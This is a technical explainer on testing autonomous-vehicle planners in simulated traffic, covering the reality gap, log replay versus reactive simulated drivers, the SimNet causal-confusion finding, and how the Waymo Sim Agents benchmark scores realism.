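# Testing autonomous vehicles in simulated traffic, and how the realism of the traffic limits what the tests show

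## What a simulated driving test consists of and what it can be asked to show

In an autonomous vehicle, software detects other road users, chooses a path and a speed, and controls the steering, brakes and accelerator. Developers test this software on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation. In a simulated test, a computer models the road, the traffic and the vehicle, and the driving software responds to the model much as it would to a real street. Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary driving and risky to stage with real people, but engineers can simulate them without injuring anyone and repeat them after every change to the software.

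The result of a simulated test is only as reliable as the models used to produce it. Traffic is especially hard to model because human drivers respond to one another and would also respond to the vehicle under test. If the simulated drivers respond differently from real ones, the vehicle may fail in a situation it would survive on the road, or pass in one it would not survive. Researchers call the difference between a simulated result and the corresponding real one the *reality gap*.

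### Why road driving alone is too slow

The most direct way to measure a vehicle's safety is to drive it and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure safety this way. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on US roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a fleet has a probability F of a death in any given mile. The chance that it covers n miles without a death is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than the benchmark, n must be so large that a fleet exactly at the benchmark rate would get through without a death only 5% of the time:

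(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / F

If F is 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That calculation assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the same reasoning requires about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only setting an upper limit on it, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same hundred cars. Less severe outcomes are much easier to study because they are more common. For reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's rate is no higher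 than the human rate.

The benchmark has barely changed since. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which implies about 273 million miles. Fleets, however, have grown. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Road driving can now settle questions about injuries that were out of reach in 2016, but only after the vehicles are in service. Because Waymo's total combines many software releases, the results also partly describe software that the company has since replaced. Developers therefore need another source of evidence to judge whether a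 new release is safe before they deploy it.

### The parts of a test

The *ego vehicle* is the vehicle whose driving software is being tested. Its software commonly works in stages. Perception identifies objects from the sensor data, localisation estimates the vehicle's own position, the *planner* chooses its path and speed, and control turns that choice into steering and braking. Some newer systems replace several of these stages with one learned model. The tester places the ego vehicle in a *scenario*, which consists of a road layout, a starting situation and the behaviour of the other road users over some seconds. The test also needs a measure that separates a pass from a fail.

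The nuPlan benchmark is a useful example because its designers published all of these parts. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues built it from 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). Each scenario begins from a recorded moment. The planner receives the map, the traffic lights and the positions of the other road users, and returns a series of target positions for the ego vehicle over the next few seconds. A controller converts those positions into a movement that a car could physically make, so a planner cannot gain points by jumping sideways. The simulator then advances the ego vehicle and the other road users by a fraction of a second, and the cycle repeats.

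At the end of the test, the planner receives a score between 0 and 1. Some measures are multipliers, so causing a collision or leaving the drivable area can reduce the whole score to zero. The others are combined in a weighted average. Progress along the route and *time to collision* (the seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion) each have a weight of 5, keeping to the speed limit has a weight of 4, and comfort has a weight of 2.

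The people who design the benchmark choose these weights, and their choices affect the results. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the example of a planner called Hydra-NeXt on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short simulated routes. The planner scores 65.89 out of 100 under one scoring protocol and 73.86 under another that counts slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit.

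### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an *open-loop* test, the tester shows the planner a recorded situation, compares its plan with what the human driver did next, and moves on to the next recorded situation without carrying out the plan. In a *closed-loop* test, the ego vehicle carries out the plan, and its actions change what it meets next. A planner that drifts slightly towards the kerb has to continue from there, so small errors can grow into a crash.

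The two kinds of test can rank the same planners in opposite order. Karnchanachari and colleagues ran four planners in three settings:

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (straight line, constant speed) | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| IDM (follows the lane and keeps its distance by a fixed rule) | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Raster (neural network) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
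| UrbanDriver (neural network trained to imitate human drivers) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

UrbanDriver is far ahead in open loop but loses to a simple rule in closed loop, where its decisions affect the situations it faces next. A closed-loop test does not necessarily contain *reactive traffic*, meaning simulated road users who respond to the ego vehicle and to one another. In the middle column, the ego vehicle moves freely among vehicles that only repeat a recording.

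*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, traces the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop results to several structural causes. Open-loop scoring only covers situations that a competent human driver got into. It often penalises a plan that differs from the human's but is equally good, such as waiting behind a parked van instead of passing it. In open-loop tests, other road users usually do not react to the plan. Closed-loop results depend on the controller, the simulated vehicle physics and chance, which a recording may not capture.

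How well an open-loop score predicts closed-loop performance depends on what it measures. Wang and colleagues compared published results for seven planners and found almost no relation between distance from the human path and closed-loop score. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving, and a correlation that weak among seven planners could easily arise by chance. They also examined NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a single four-second plan against recorded traffic on collisions, progress and similar measures. Across eight planners, the NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score.

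This is a large improvement, but eight planners is a small sample, and some still ranked differently in the two tests. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight in NAVSIM, but came third there overall and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving. That explanation is not entirely convincing, because the protocol used for this comparison counts slow driving separately. The closed-loop score also comes from a simulator, so a correlation of 0.90 shows that two artificial tests largely agree, which is weaker evidence than agreement with results from real roads.

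### Simulating positions or simulating sensors

Some simulators give the planner only a list of objects with their locations and speeds, as in most nuPlan tests. Others also generate what the ego vehicle's cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) would register, so the perception software has to detect the objects. Sensor simulation takes more computing, but a system that goes directly from images to driving decisions cannot be tested in closed loop without it. Recorded images are not enough because once the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path, no recorded image shows the street from its new position.

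A test that gives the planner only the positions of other road users leaves out perception errors. Karnchanachari and colleagues roughly estimated the effect of this omission by adding errors to the size and position of detected road users. UrbanDriver's score in reactive traffic fell from 0.67 to 0.64. This drop is small compared with the differences between planners in the table, but errors of this kind do not include failing to detect a pedestrian at all.

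### Four ways to move the other vehicles

*Log replay* moves the other road users along their recorded paths, whatever the ego vehicle does. Their movements were real responses to the car that made the recording, so they become unrealistic when the ego vehicle drives differently.

*Hand-written rules* compute each vehicle's next move from a formula. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets a car's speed according to the vehicle in front, and a companion rule called MOBIL handles lane changes. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026), such rules capture important features of traffic as a whole but do not easily reproduce the variety among individual drivers.

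*Models learned from recordings* are neural networks that use the situation around a vehicle to predict what a human driver would do. They can produce more varied behaviour than a formula, but may behave oddly in situations that the recordings do not contain.

*Adversarial search* chooses the other road users' behaviour to make the ego vehicle fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure. The tester picks a measure of danger, often the smallest distance between two vehicles, and an algorithm adjusts the disturbances from run to run until that distance reaches zero. The tester can add a penalty for unlikely behaviour to steer the search away from implausible crashes.

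A single simulator may mix these methods. In nuPlan's reactive setting, vehicles follow IDM, but pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements because the designers considered their behaviour too hard to model.

### False alarms, false confidence and kinds of realism

A *false alarm* is a simulated failure that would not occur in reality. For example, the ego vehicle may brake for a pedestrian earlier than the human driver did in the recording. With log replay, the car behind continues at its recorded speed and hits the ego vehicle, whereas a real driver would have slowed down. *False confidence* comes from a simulated pass that hides a failure that would occur in reality. If every simulated driver makes room, a planner that forces its way into gaps that are too small will keep passing tests, but it may fail on the road when a real driver does not give way.

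False confidence puts a dangerous vehicle on the road. False alarms, by contrast, make engineers chase faults in the simulator instead of the vehicle, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. This wastes time and may also lead engineers to make the planner worse to pass an unrealistic test.

Either error can come from several parts of a simulation, so calling a simulator "realistic" means little without specifying in what respect. Realism of *behaviour* concerns what other road users do and how they respond. Realism of *sensor data* concerns whether simulated camera and lidar signals lead the perception software to the same conclusions as real ones. Realism of *vehicle dynamics* concerns whether the simulated car brakes, grips and turns like the physical car. If it stops three metres too early on a wet road, the simulation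 can show a near miss where the real car would have collided. Improving one kind of realism does not improve the others. Rahmani and colleagues complain that existing tools mostly pursue graphical realism, while their simulated drivers obey simple rules.

Behaviour is the main concern here, and it is harder to check than the other two. An engineer can measure a car's braking distance on a track and correct the model, but has no equivalent way to measure what the driver in the next lane would have done if the ego vehicle had pulled out a second earlier. The recording contains only what that driver did given the ego vehicle's actual timing.

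### Three claims that a test may support

Testers run simulations to show that a particular fault exists, that system A is better than system B, or that a system crashes at a certain rate. Corso and colleagues precisely define fault-finding and rate estimation. Let x stand for everything the other road users do during a scenario, and p(x) for how likely that behavior is in real traffic. Finding a fault requires only one x that ends in a failure, while estimating the failure rate requires the combined probability of every such x.

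The easiest claim to support with a simulated test is that a fault exists. One scenario is enough, provided that it could happen and that the ego vehicle would respond in the same way on a real road. The other road users' behaviour has to be plausible, including their reactions in the last seconds before the impact, but it does not have to be common. A crash with a driver who runs a red light is good evidence against a planner that never checks for such drivers. However, such a test cannot show how many other faults there are. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that fault-finding methods often settle on one failure, perhaps the most likely or the most severe, and leave others unexplored. A search that finds no failures is even weaker evidence, since the algorithm may have looked in the wrong places.

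A simulated test can rank two systems correctly even if it is quite unrealistic, as long as its errors affect both equally. If the simulated brakes are slightly too strong for both A and B, the better driver will probably still come out ahead. The ranking becomes unreliable when an error favours one system. In nuPlan's reactive setting, the surrounding vehicles follow IDM, and so does the planner that won. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may have given it an unfair advantage. A fair comparison therefore needs simulated drivers who respond sensibly to each system's driving style, cautious or assertive, and a scoring rule that both sides would accept.

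Estimating a crash rate requires the most realistic traffic, because simulated drivers must behave as real drivers do and do each thing as often. If they run red lights half as often as real drivers, the simulator will produce about half as many crashes of that type, even if each scenario looks realistic. Such estimates usually start with *naturalistic traffic*, which aims to show each behaviour as often as it occurs in real traffic. Most simulated miles are then as uneventful as real ones, so researchers have developed statistical methods, such as importance sampling, to reduce the number of miles needed. No such method can restore conditions missing from the recordings on which the traffic is based. The nuPlan recordings exclude night driving and heavy rain, so a crash rate based on them alone would apply only to daytime driving without heavy rain in four cities.

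## The SimNet experiment on replayed traffic

Log replay is the easiest way to fill a simulated road. Developers already have the recordings, and every vehicle moves as a real one did. Suo, Wong and colleagues wrote in *MIXSIM* (2023) that the self-driving industry still relied largely on replay. In *SimNet* (2021), Bergamini, Ye and colleagues at Level 5, the self-driving division of the ride-hailing company Lyft, tested one planner both in replayed traffic and in traffic that could respond to it. They found that replay produced dozens of rear-end collisions that disappeared once the other drivers could react, and that it also hid a serious fault in the planner.

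### What goes wrong when the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path

Suppose a recording shows two cars travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 10 m apart. The front car made the recording, so the ego vehicle takes its place in the simulation. The planner is more cautious than the human driver was and brakes at 2 m/s². The replayed car behind continues at 15 m/s. After t seconds, the ego vehicle is ½ × 2 × t² = t² metres behind its recorded position, so the gap in metres is

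10 − t², which reaches zero at t = √10 ≈ 3.2 s

A real driver would respond. Suppose the driver behind takes 1 s to react and then brakes at 3 m/s². By the end of that first second, the gap has shrunk to 9 m and the follower is travelling 2 m/s faster than the ego vehicle. The follower then loses speed 1 m/s² faster than the ego vehicle does, so their speeds are equal after another 2 s. In that time the gap shrinks by 2 m to its minimum of 7 m, and then it starts to grow. The cars never touch, so the collision in the replay is a false alarm.

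The planner can cause a collision even without braking. If it drives 1 m/s slower than the human did, the replayed car hits it after 10 s.

Suo and colleagues measured this effect in simulated motorway scenarios designed so that sensible drivers could avoid a collision. When the ego vehicle braked, 2.92% of the replayed vehicles collided, compared with 1.28% of the vehicles controlled by their reactive model. When the ego vehicle drove aggressively, the figures were 2.01% and 1.42%. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) chose ego paths that conflict with the recorded traffic, and replay produced a collision in 83% of scenarios.

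Replay can also make a planner look safer than it is. For example, a recording might show a human driver signalling and waiting, and a car in the next lane slowing down to make room. If an aggressive planner takes the same gap without signalling, the replayed car still slows down, because it did so in the recording, and the planner passes the test. On the road, the other driver might not have noticed the autonomous vehicle in time, or might have refused to give way.

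In replayed traffic, the dangerous situation sometimes never arises. *Validity Learning on Failures* (Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a parked car pulls out when the ego vehicle reaches a certain point. Replay cannot enforce that condition, because the parked car leaves at the recorded time. If the ego vehicle arrives late, the road may already be clear, and it passes without facing the hazard.

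It can also be hard to tell whether a failure in replayed traffic is the planner's fault. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a planner that learned to drive among vehicles controlled by copies of itself. It succeeded less often among replayed vehicles, apparently because its merges relied on other vehicles responding. Those failures are false alarms if real drivers would have made room, but the recording doesn't show whether they would have.

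All of these problems come from fixing the movements in advance, so they also affect computer-generated traffic. Chang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation*, point out that a program that generates a whole scenario from past movements cannot respond to what happens during the test. An adversarial vehicle on a fixed path cannot respond either. Even a model that recalculates movements during the test may barely react. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) describes an attempt to replace replay with a prediction model that guided each vehicle towards its recorded destination. The vehicles largely ignored the ego vehicle and retraced their recorded paths.

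### How SimNet generates traffic

SimNet calculates the traffic one step at a time. The state sₜ contains the position, orientation, size and speed of every nearby road user at step t. The probability of a whole sequence of states is

p(s₁, s₂, …, s_T) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(s_T | s_T₋₁)

This is a *Markov process*, which means the next state depends only on the present one. SimNet also assumes that road users choose their next moves independently, based on the same present state, so they respond to one another one step later. The planner moves the ego vehicle within the same cycle. If the ego vehicle brakes, the present state at the next step includes its lower speed, and the car behind can slow down too.

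A neural network controls the other road users. For each one, it receives an overhead picture of the surrounding road and traffic and returns a steering angle and a speed. Bergamini and colleagues trained the network on more than 1,000 hours of driving recorded by 20 self-driving vehicles. A simulation can start from a recorded moment or from a traffic situation generated by a second network.

The formula allows many different futures from the same starting point, but Suo and colleagues describe SimNet's trained driving model as deterministic, meaning it always makes the same move in the same situation. This matters little when engineers are looking for a fault, but it makes the model poorly suited to estimating how often real drivers would do something unusual.

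Bergamini and colleagues evaluated the traffic in two ways, using 960 scenes for each. For *displacement*, the ego vehicle repeated its recorded path, and they measured how far the other simulated road users ended up from their recorded positions. After 5 s, the average distance was 4.28 m for a network trained on 10 hours of data, 3.19 m with 100 hours and 2.99 m with 1,000 hours. For *reactivity*, they placed a stationary car in front of a moving one and measured the share of scenes without a collision. The share was 0.97 for SimNet with the full training data, 0.95 for SimNet with only 10 hours and 0 for log replay.

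Log replay has a perfect displacement score of 0 m because it copies the recording. Displacement therefore cannot show whether traffic is suitable for testing a planner that drives differently from the recorded car. It also penalises a simulated driver who turns left where the real one went straight, even if both choices were plausible. The reactivity test only requires drivers to stop for an obstacle, so a model that braked at everything would get full marks. Neither measure tests how drivers negotiate a merge.

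### The same planner in both kinds of traffic

The planner in the experiment was based on ChauffeurNet, a neural network that learns to drive by imitating human drivers. Bergamini and colleagues added artificial deviations to its training data so that it would learn to recover from small mistakes. They then counted its errors in replayed traffic and in SimNet:

| Error | Log replay | SimNet |
|---|---:|---:|
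| Rear collisions | 60 | 2 |
| Passiveness | 32 | 124 |
| Side collisions | 4 | 9 |
| Front collisions | 2 | 2 |
| Displacement error | 19 | 27 |
| Distance from the reference path | 2 | 2 |

Here, displacement error refers to the planner's own driving, and passiveness includes failing to start at a green light. The largest changes were that rear collisions almost vanished and passiveness nearly quadrupled.

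To find out why, Bergamini and colleagues examined individual failures. In some of the rear collisions under replay, the ego vehicle was driving slightly slower than the human had, and the car behind did not adjust. These were false alarms like the one in the braking example. In others, the ego vehicle did not start at a green light and the replayed car behind drove into it. The planner had made a real mistake, but the collision was unrealistic because a human driver would normally have waited. In SimNet the car behind did wait, so the same mistake could appear as passiveness instead.

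This explains only part of the increase. Passiveness errors rose by 92, but replay had produced only 60 rear collisions. Even if every one of those collisions had become a passiveness error, 32 of the additional errors would remain unexplained.

### The planner that waited for the car behind

The remaining errors led the researchers to a fault that replay had hidden. At intersections, the planner would not start moving if the vehicles around it were stationary. In one example, it waited for the car behind to move slightly before setting off.

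The likely reason is that cars waiting at a light tend to start at about the same time, so a network trained to imitate human drivers can learn to go when its neighbours move. In replayed traffic, the car behind always starts at the recorded time. It did so because the human driver in front had started, so its movement reveals what the human did. In SimNet, the car behind and the ego vehicle wait for each other, and neither moves.

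Researchers call this kind of mistake *causal confusion*, meaning that the network bases its decision on something that accompanies the correct action but does not cause it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the light may learn to brake when the light is on rather than when there is an obstacle. They also cite driving experiments in which networks with access to the car's past movements performed better on recorded data but drove worse. Tests on recorded data cannot expose such a mistake as long as the data contains the misleading clue.

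### How much the experiment proves

Bergamini and colleagues confirmed that SimNet's own drivers, which also learned by imitation, had the same flaw and could wait for neighbouring vehicles to move. This makes the figure of 124 hard to interpret. On a real road, drivers in the next lane would usually set off when the light turned green, which might prompt the planner to start. In SimNet they might stay where they were, so the planner could get stuck more often than it would in reality.

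The fault is still credible. A real driver directly behind the ego vehicle cannot set off first, so a planner that waits for that driver to move could block a single-lane road. The experiment is good evidence that the planner relied on the wrong signal, but not of how often this would cause a problem.

The experiment also tested only one planner, which used the same type of input and the same underlying network design as SimNet. The researchers decided which failures were realistic by examining them, without comparing the results with driving on a road or track. The increase in side collisions from 4 to 9 could mean that responsive traffic exposed more planner errors, or that SimNet's vehicles drove into the ego vehicle.

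Later studies give reason to take the second possibility seriously. Chang and colleagues simulated traffic at a roundabout and found that learned drivers could leave the road or move jerkily after a few steps. Suo and colleagues tested drivers that were trained with SimNet's method but guided along their recorded paths. When the ego vehicle braked, 4.70% of them collided, compared with 2.92% for replay.

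Another problem arises when a model designed to control every vehicle does not control the ego vehicle. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi et al., 2025) gives an example from TrafficBots V1.5, a learned traffic model. When the model controlled every vehicle, the ego vehicle drove through an intersection without slowing. When the researchers made the ego vehicle stop at a yellow light, as it had in the recording, the car behind ran into it. Across 4,393 scenarios, taking control of the ego vehicle away from the model lowered the realism score by more than 0.05 in about a quarter of them. A gap of 0.05 separated TrafficBots from the leading model on a public benchmark at the time. Reactive traffic can thus produce the same false rear-end collisions as replay if the simulated drivers react badly.

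### When replay is good enough

According to *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), any departure from the recording makes the interactions in a replay unrealistic. This is strictly true, but a small departure may not affect the result. If the ego vehicle brakes at 1 m/s² where the human kept a steady speed, it is half a metre behind its recorded position after 1 s, 8 m behind after 4 s and 50 m behind after 10 s. A real driver behind might not have reacted during the first second, just as the replayed vehicle does not.

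Replay also gives every planner exactly the same traffic and avoids the strange behaviour that learned drivers sometimes produce. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that still uses replay, cites its repeatability and realistic recorded movements, but acknowledges that the other vehicles cannot react. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes a system trained in reactive traffic but tested in replay so that errors in the traffic model would not affect its score, though this does not remove the false alarms.

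The evidence for short replays comes mainly from NAVSIM, the benchmark that scores a single four-second plan. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues compared its scores with closed-loop results for 151 planners (*NAVSIM*, 2024). Agreement improved when they shortened the closed-loop simulation from 15 s to 4 s. Replacing the replayed vehicles in that simulation with vehicles that followed the IDM rule made little difference to the agreement. However, IDM traffic is quite simple, so more human-like drivers might make a larger difference.

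NAVSIM's scoring also avoids some false alarms by not penalizing the planner for certain collisions, including some in which another vehicle hits it from behind. This is sensible when the vehicle behind cannot brake, but a planner may also avoid a penalty for stopping without good reason. Dauner and colleagues suspect that this is one reason a system with only forward-facing cameras scored almost as well as systems with a view all around the car.

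Longer recordings can still be useful if testers divide them into short pieces. Arasteh and colleagues used overlapping 12-second scenarios, so that the ego vehicle repeatedly returned to its recorded position before it could drift too far. They compared four ways of training a planner, both in replay and in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with reactive traffic. The order was the same in both:

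| Training method | Success in replay | Success in reactive CARLA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Imitation | 69.00% | 48.69% |
| Validity learning on expert data | 70.20% | 49.23% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 75.15% | 60.41% |
| Validity learning on failures | 82.16% | 72.25% |

Validity learning trains the planner to recognise safe and lawful paths instead of copying one human path. The matching order suggests that short replays can help developers choose between versions of a planner, although four versions of one design are a small sample. The success rates differ considerably between the two tests, which used different sets of scenarios, so the replay figures do not predict the reactive ones.

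The strongest current evidence on short tests comes from NAVSIM's successor, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025). The test first scores a four-second plan. It then places the planner in several prepared situations near the point where that plan ends and scores a new four-second plan in each, giving the most weight to the situations closest to that point. Across 83 planners, the combined score correlated at 0.89 with the result of an eight-second closed-loop simulation, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage test.

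These results are better evidence for short tests than for replay, because Cao and colleagues replaced the recorded vehicles with IDM traffic to make the simulation more realistic. Pedestrians still followed their recorded paths. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their scores predict performance on real roads.

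## Two benchmarks that score simulated drivers

Reactive traffic improves on replay only if the simulated drivers react sensibly, and SimNet's test of this with a stationary car was easy to pass. Researchers now compare simulated drivers on public benchmarks, the best known of which is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. It began in 2023 and scores how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. ReactSim-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues released in June 2026, instead scores how simulated drivers respond when the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path. Models that do well on one benchmark don't necessarily do well on the other, partly because of how they learn to drive.

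### Next-token models

Many of the leading simulated drivers are *next-token models*. They repeatedly predict the next movement, just as a language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. SMART, which won Waymo's challenge in 2024, is a common starting point for newer models.

The developers first build a vocabulary of movements. They cut recorded paths into pieces of about half a second, group similar pieces and choose one movement to represent each group. An entry might be "7.5 m straight ahead" or "6 m ahead while turning 4° to the left". Cars, pedestrians and cyclists each have their own vocabulary. The size of the vocabulary and the length of the pieces vary. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) used 200 entries for vehicles, each lasting a fifth of a second.

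The developers then rewrite the recordings as sequences of these movements and train a neural network to predict the next one. The network receives the map and the past movements of everyone in the scene. For each road user, it gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability, and training raises the probability of the movement that the real road user made. The probability of a complete next step is

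p(everyone's next movement | past, map) = p(movement of road user 1 | past, map) × p(movement of road user 2 | past, map) × …

The simulator draws one movement for each road user according to these probabilities, moves them all, adds the new positions to the history and repeats. With half-second movements, an 8-second rollout takes 16 steps. A car approaching a junction might have a 70% chance of continuing, a 20% chance of slowing down and a 10% chance of turning, so several rollouts from the same start can produce different traffic. SimNet's drivers lacked this variety. But as in SimNet, road users choose independently within a step, so two cars can move into the same gap at once.

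A fixed vocabulary also has drawbacks. The model has to replace any movement missing from the vocabulary with the nearest available one (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026, *Flow-ERD*). Because each movement lasts half a second, simulated drivers may also be less responsive in fast-changing traffic (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026, *RLFTSim*). At 15 m/s, a car travels 7.5 m before its driver can choose another movement.

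### Diffusion models

Diffusion models do not need a vocabulary. They start with random numbers and gradually turn them into a plausible set of movements. Hwang and colleagues use a variant called flow matching. During training, they mix a recorded movement x₁ with random noise x₀ in varying proportions:

x = (1 − λ)x₀ + λx₁, with λ between 0 and 1

The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. In a simulation, it starts from pure noise and follows its predictions in 16 small steps to produce 2 s of movement for each road user. The simulator carries out the first half-second, and then the network generates a new plan.

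Such a model can produce impossible movements, such as a car sliding sideways. Flow-ERD prevents this by converting the network's output into motion with separate rules for wheeled vehicles and pedestrians. Other diffusion models add guidance. VBD, for example, first predicts where each road user is heading and then uses these goals to shape the paths.

### How errors build up during a rollout

Both kinds of model usually learn by imitation. The history they receive comes from a recording during training, but from their own previous output in a simulation. Small errors therefore grow, as they do for a planner in a closed-loop test. Once a simulated driver drifts into a position that few real drivers were in, the network's training data contains few examples of how to continue. Researchers call this mismatch between training and simulation *covariate shift*.

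*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes a flow-matching model trained only on recorded histories. At the end of an 8-second rollout, the model's simulated road users were off the road about 1.3 to 1.9 times as often as those in the recordings.

*Closed-loop fine-tuning* reduces the problem by training the model further on its own rollouts. A widely used method is CATK ("closest among top K"). At each step, it takes the K movements to which the model assigns the highest probabilities and chooses the one that ends nearest to the recorded position. The rollout therefore strays a little from the recording, as a real simulation would, and the model learns which movement would bring the road user back.

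This makes rollouts more stable, but it also teaches simulated drivers to return to the recorded path, which Ahmadi and colleagues note is not always realistic. If a simulated driver is about to hit someone, swerving back towards where the real driver was may be the wrong response. The same problem arises when the ego vehicle does something new and the recorded path is no longer safe.

### Self-play

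In *self-play*, simulated drivers learn by trial and error among copies of themselves. They gain points for reaching a destination and lose points for colliding or leaving the road. They face the consequences of their mistakes throughout training, so they get plenty of practice at recovering from them and responding to other drivers.

However, these rewards don't require self-play drivers to drive like people. Chang and colleagues observe that such drivers may accelerate unnaturally to reach a goal sooner or turn too sharply to avoid a collision. Their method, SPACeR, keeps self-play close to human driving by deducting points when a simulated driver's choices differ too much from the probabilities given by a next-token model trained on recordings. Its network has about 65,000 parameters, compared with about 3.2 million for the CATK model in the same study, and runs roughly ten times as fast.

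### How Waymo's challenge measures realism

Waymo's challenge uses recordings that last 9.1 s, with ten positions per second. Entrants receive the map and the first 1.1 s of movement, and must simulate the remaining 8 s for up to 128 road users, 32 times over. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the aim is to match the range of what real road users might do next. Only one of those futures happened, so the scorer measures how probable it was given the 32 simulated ones.

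It does this separately for ten features. Four describe a road user's motion: speed, acceleration, turning rate and how quickly the turning rate changes. Three describe interaction: collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision. The other three concern the road: leaving it, distance from its edge and running red lights.

Take the speed of one car. Over 32 rollouts of 80 steps, the simulation produces 2,560 speeds for it. The scorer sorts these into bins, 20 of them in Ahmadi and colleagues' description, and finds the bin that contains the real car's speed at a given moment. If 512 of the 2,560 simulated speeds are in that bin, the likelihood is 512 / 2,560 = 0.2. For N such likelihoods, covering different moments and road users, the score for the feature is their geometric mean:

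feature score = (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

The geometric mean of the likelihoods 0.2 and 0.05 is 0.1, whereas their ordinary average is 0.125. The geometric mean therefore penalises a model heavily for treating something that happened as very unlikely.

The final realism score is a weighted average of the feature scores. The published results fit weights of 20% for motion, 45% for interaction and 35% for the road. For Flow-ERD, this gives

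0.20 × 0.5062 + 0.45 × 0.8110 + 0.35 × 0.9190 = 0.7878

That is the highest score in the latest published comparison. Waymo's *Challenges* page states that the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open. These are selected results under the 2025 rules, which added the red-light feature:

| Model | Method | Motion | Interaction | Road | Realism |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
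| Constant velocity | Everyone keeps their present motion | 0.2253 | 0.4327 | 0.4535 | 0.3985 |
| VBD | Diffusion | 0.4169 | 0.7819 | 0.8137 | 0.7200 |
| SMART | Next-token | 0.4854 | 0.8089 | 0.9153 | 0.7814 |
| CATK | SMART with closed-loop fine-tuning | 0.4931 | 0.8106 | 0.9177 | 0.7846 |
| TrajTok | Next-token with an improved vocabulary | 0.4887 | 0.8116 | 0.9207 | 0.7852 |
| Flow-ERD | Flow matching with closed-loop fine-tuning | 0.5062 | 0.8110 | 0.9190 | 0.7878 |
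| The recorded drive itself | Exact copy of the real future | 0.5565 | 0.8576 | 0.9593 | 0.8330 |

Even a perfect copy of the recording scores only 0.8330, because the scorer pools values from the whole rollout. If a real car spends half its time at 5 m/s and half at 10 m/s, only half of the copied speeds match its speed at any moment, and the likelihood is 0.5. So the useful range of scores is much narrower than 0 to 1. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 on the 2024 version for traffic from SUMO, a long-established simulator that uses hand-written rules. The scores of SMART and Flow-ERD differ by only 0.0064.

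### What the realism score rewards

Some developers now train their models directly on the realism score. Ahmadi and colleagues generate a group of rollouts, recalculate the group's score with each rollout left out, and reward the rollouts whose removal lowers the score. This raised SMART's score on a validation set from 0.7804 to 0.7830. When they instead rewarded drivers only for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, the score fell to 0.7786. They suggest that the leading scores may be so close partly because the measure has reached its limits, and not because the simulated drivers are almost perfect.

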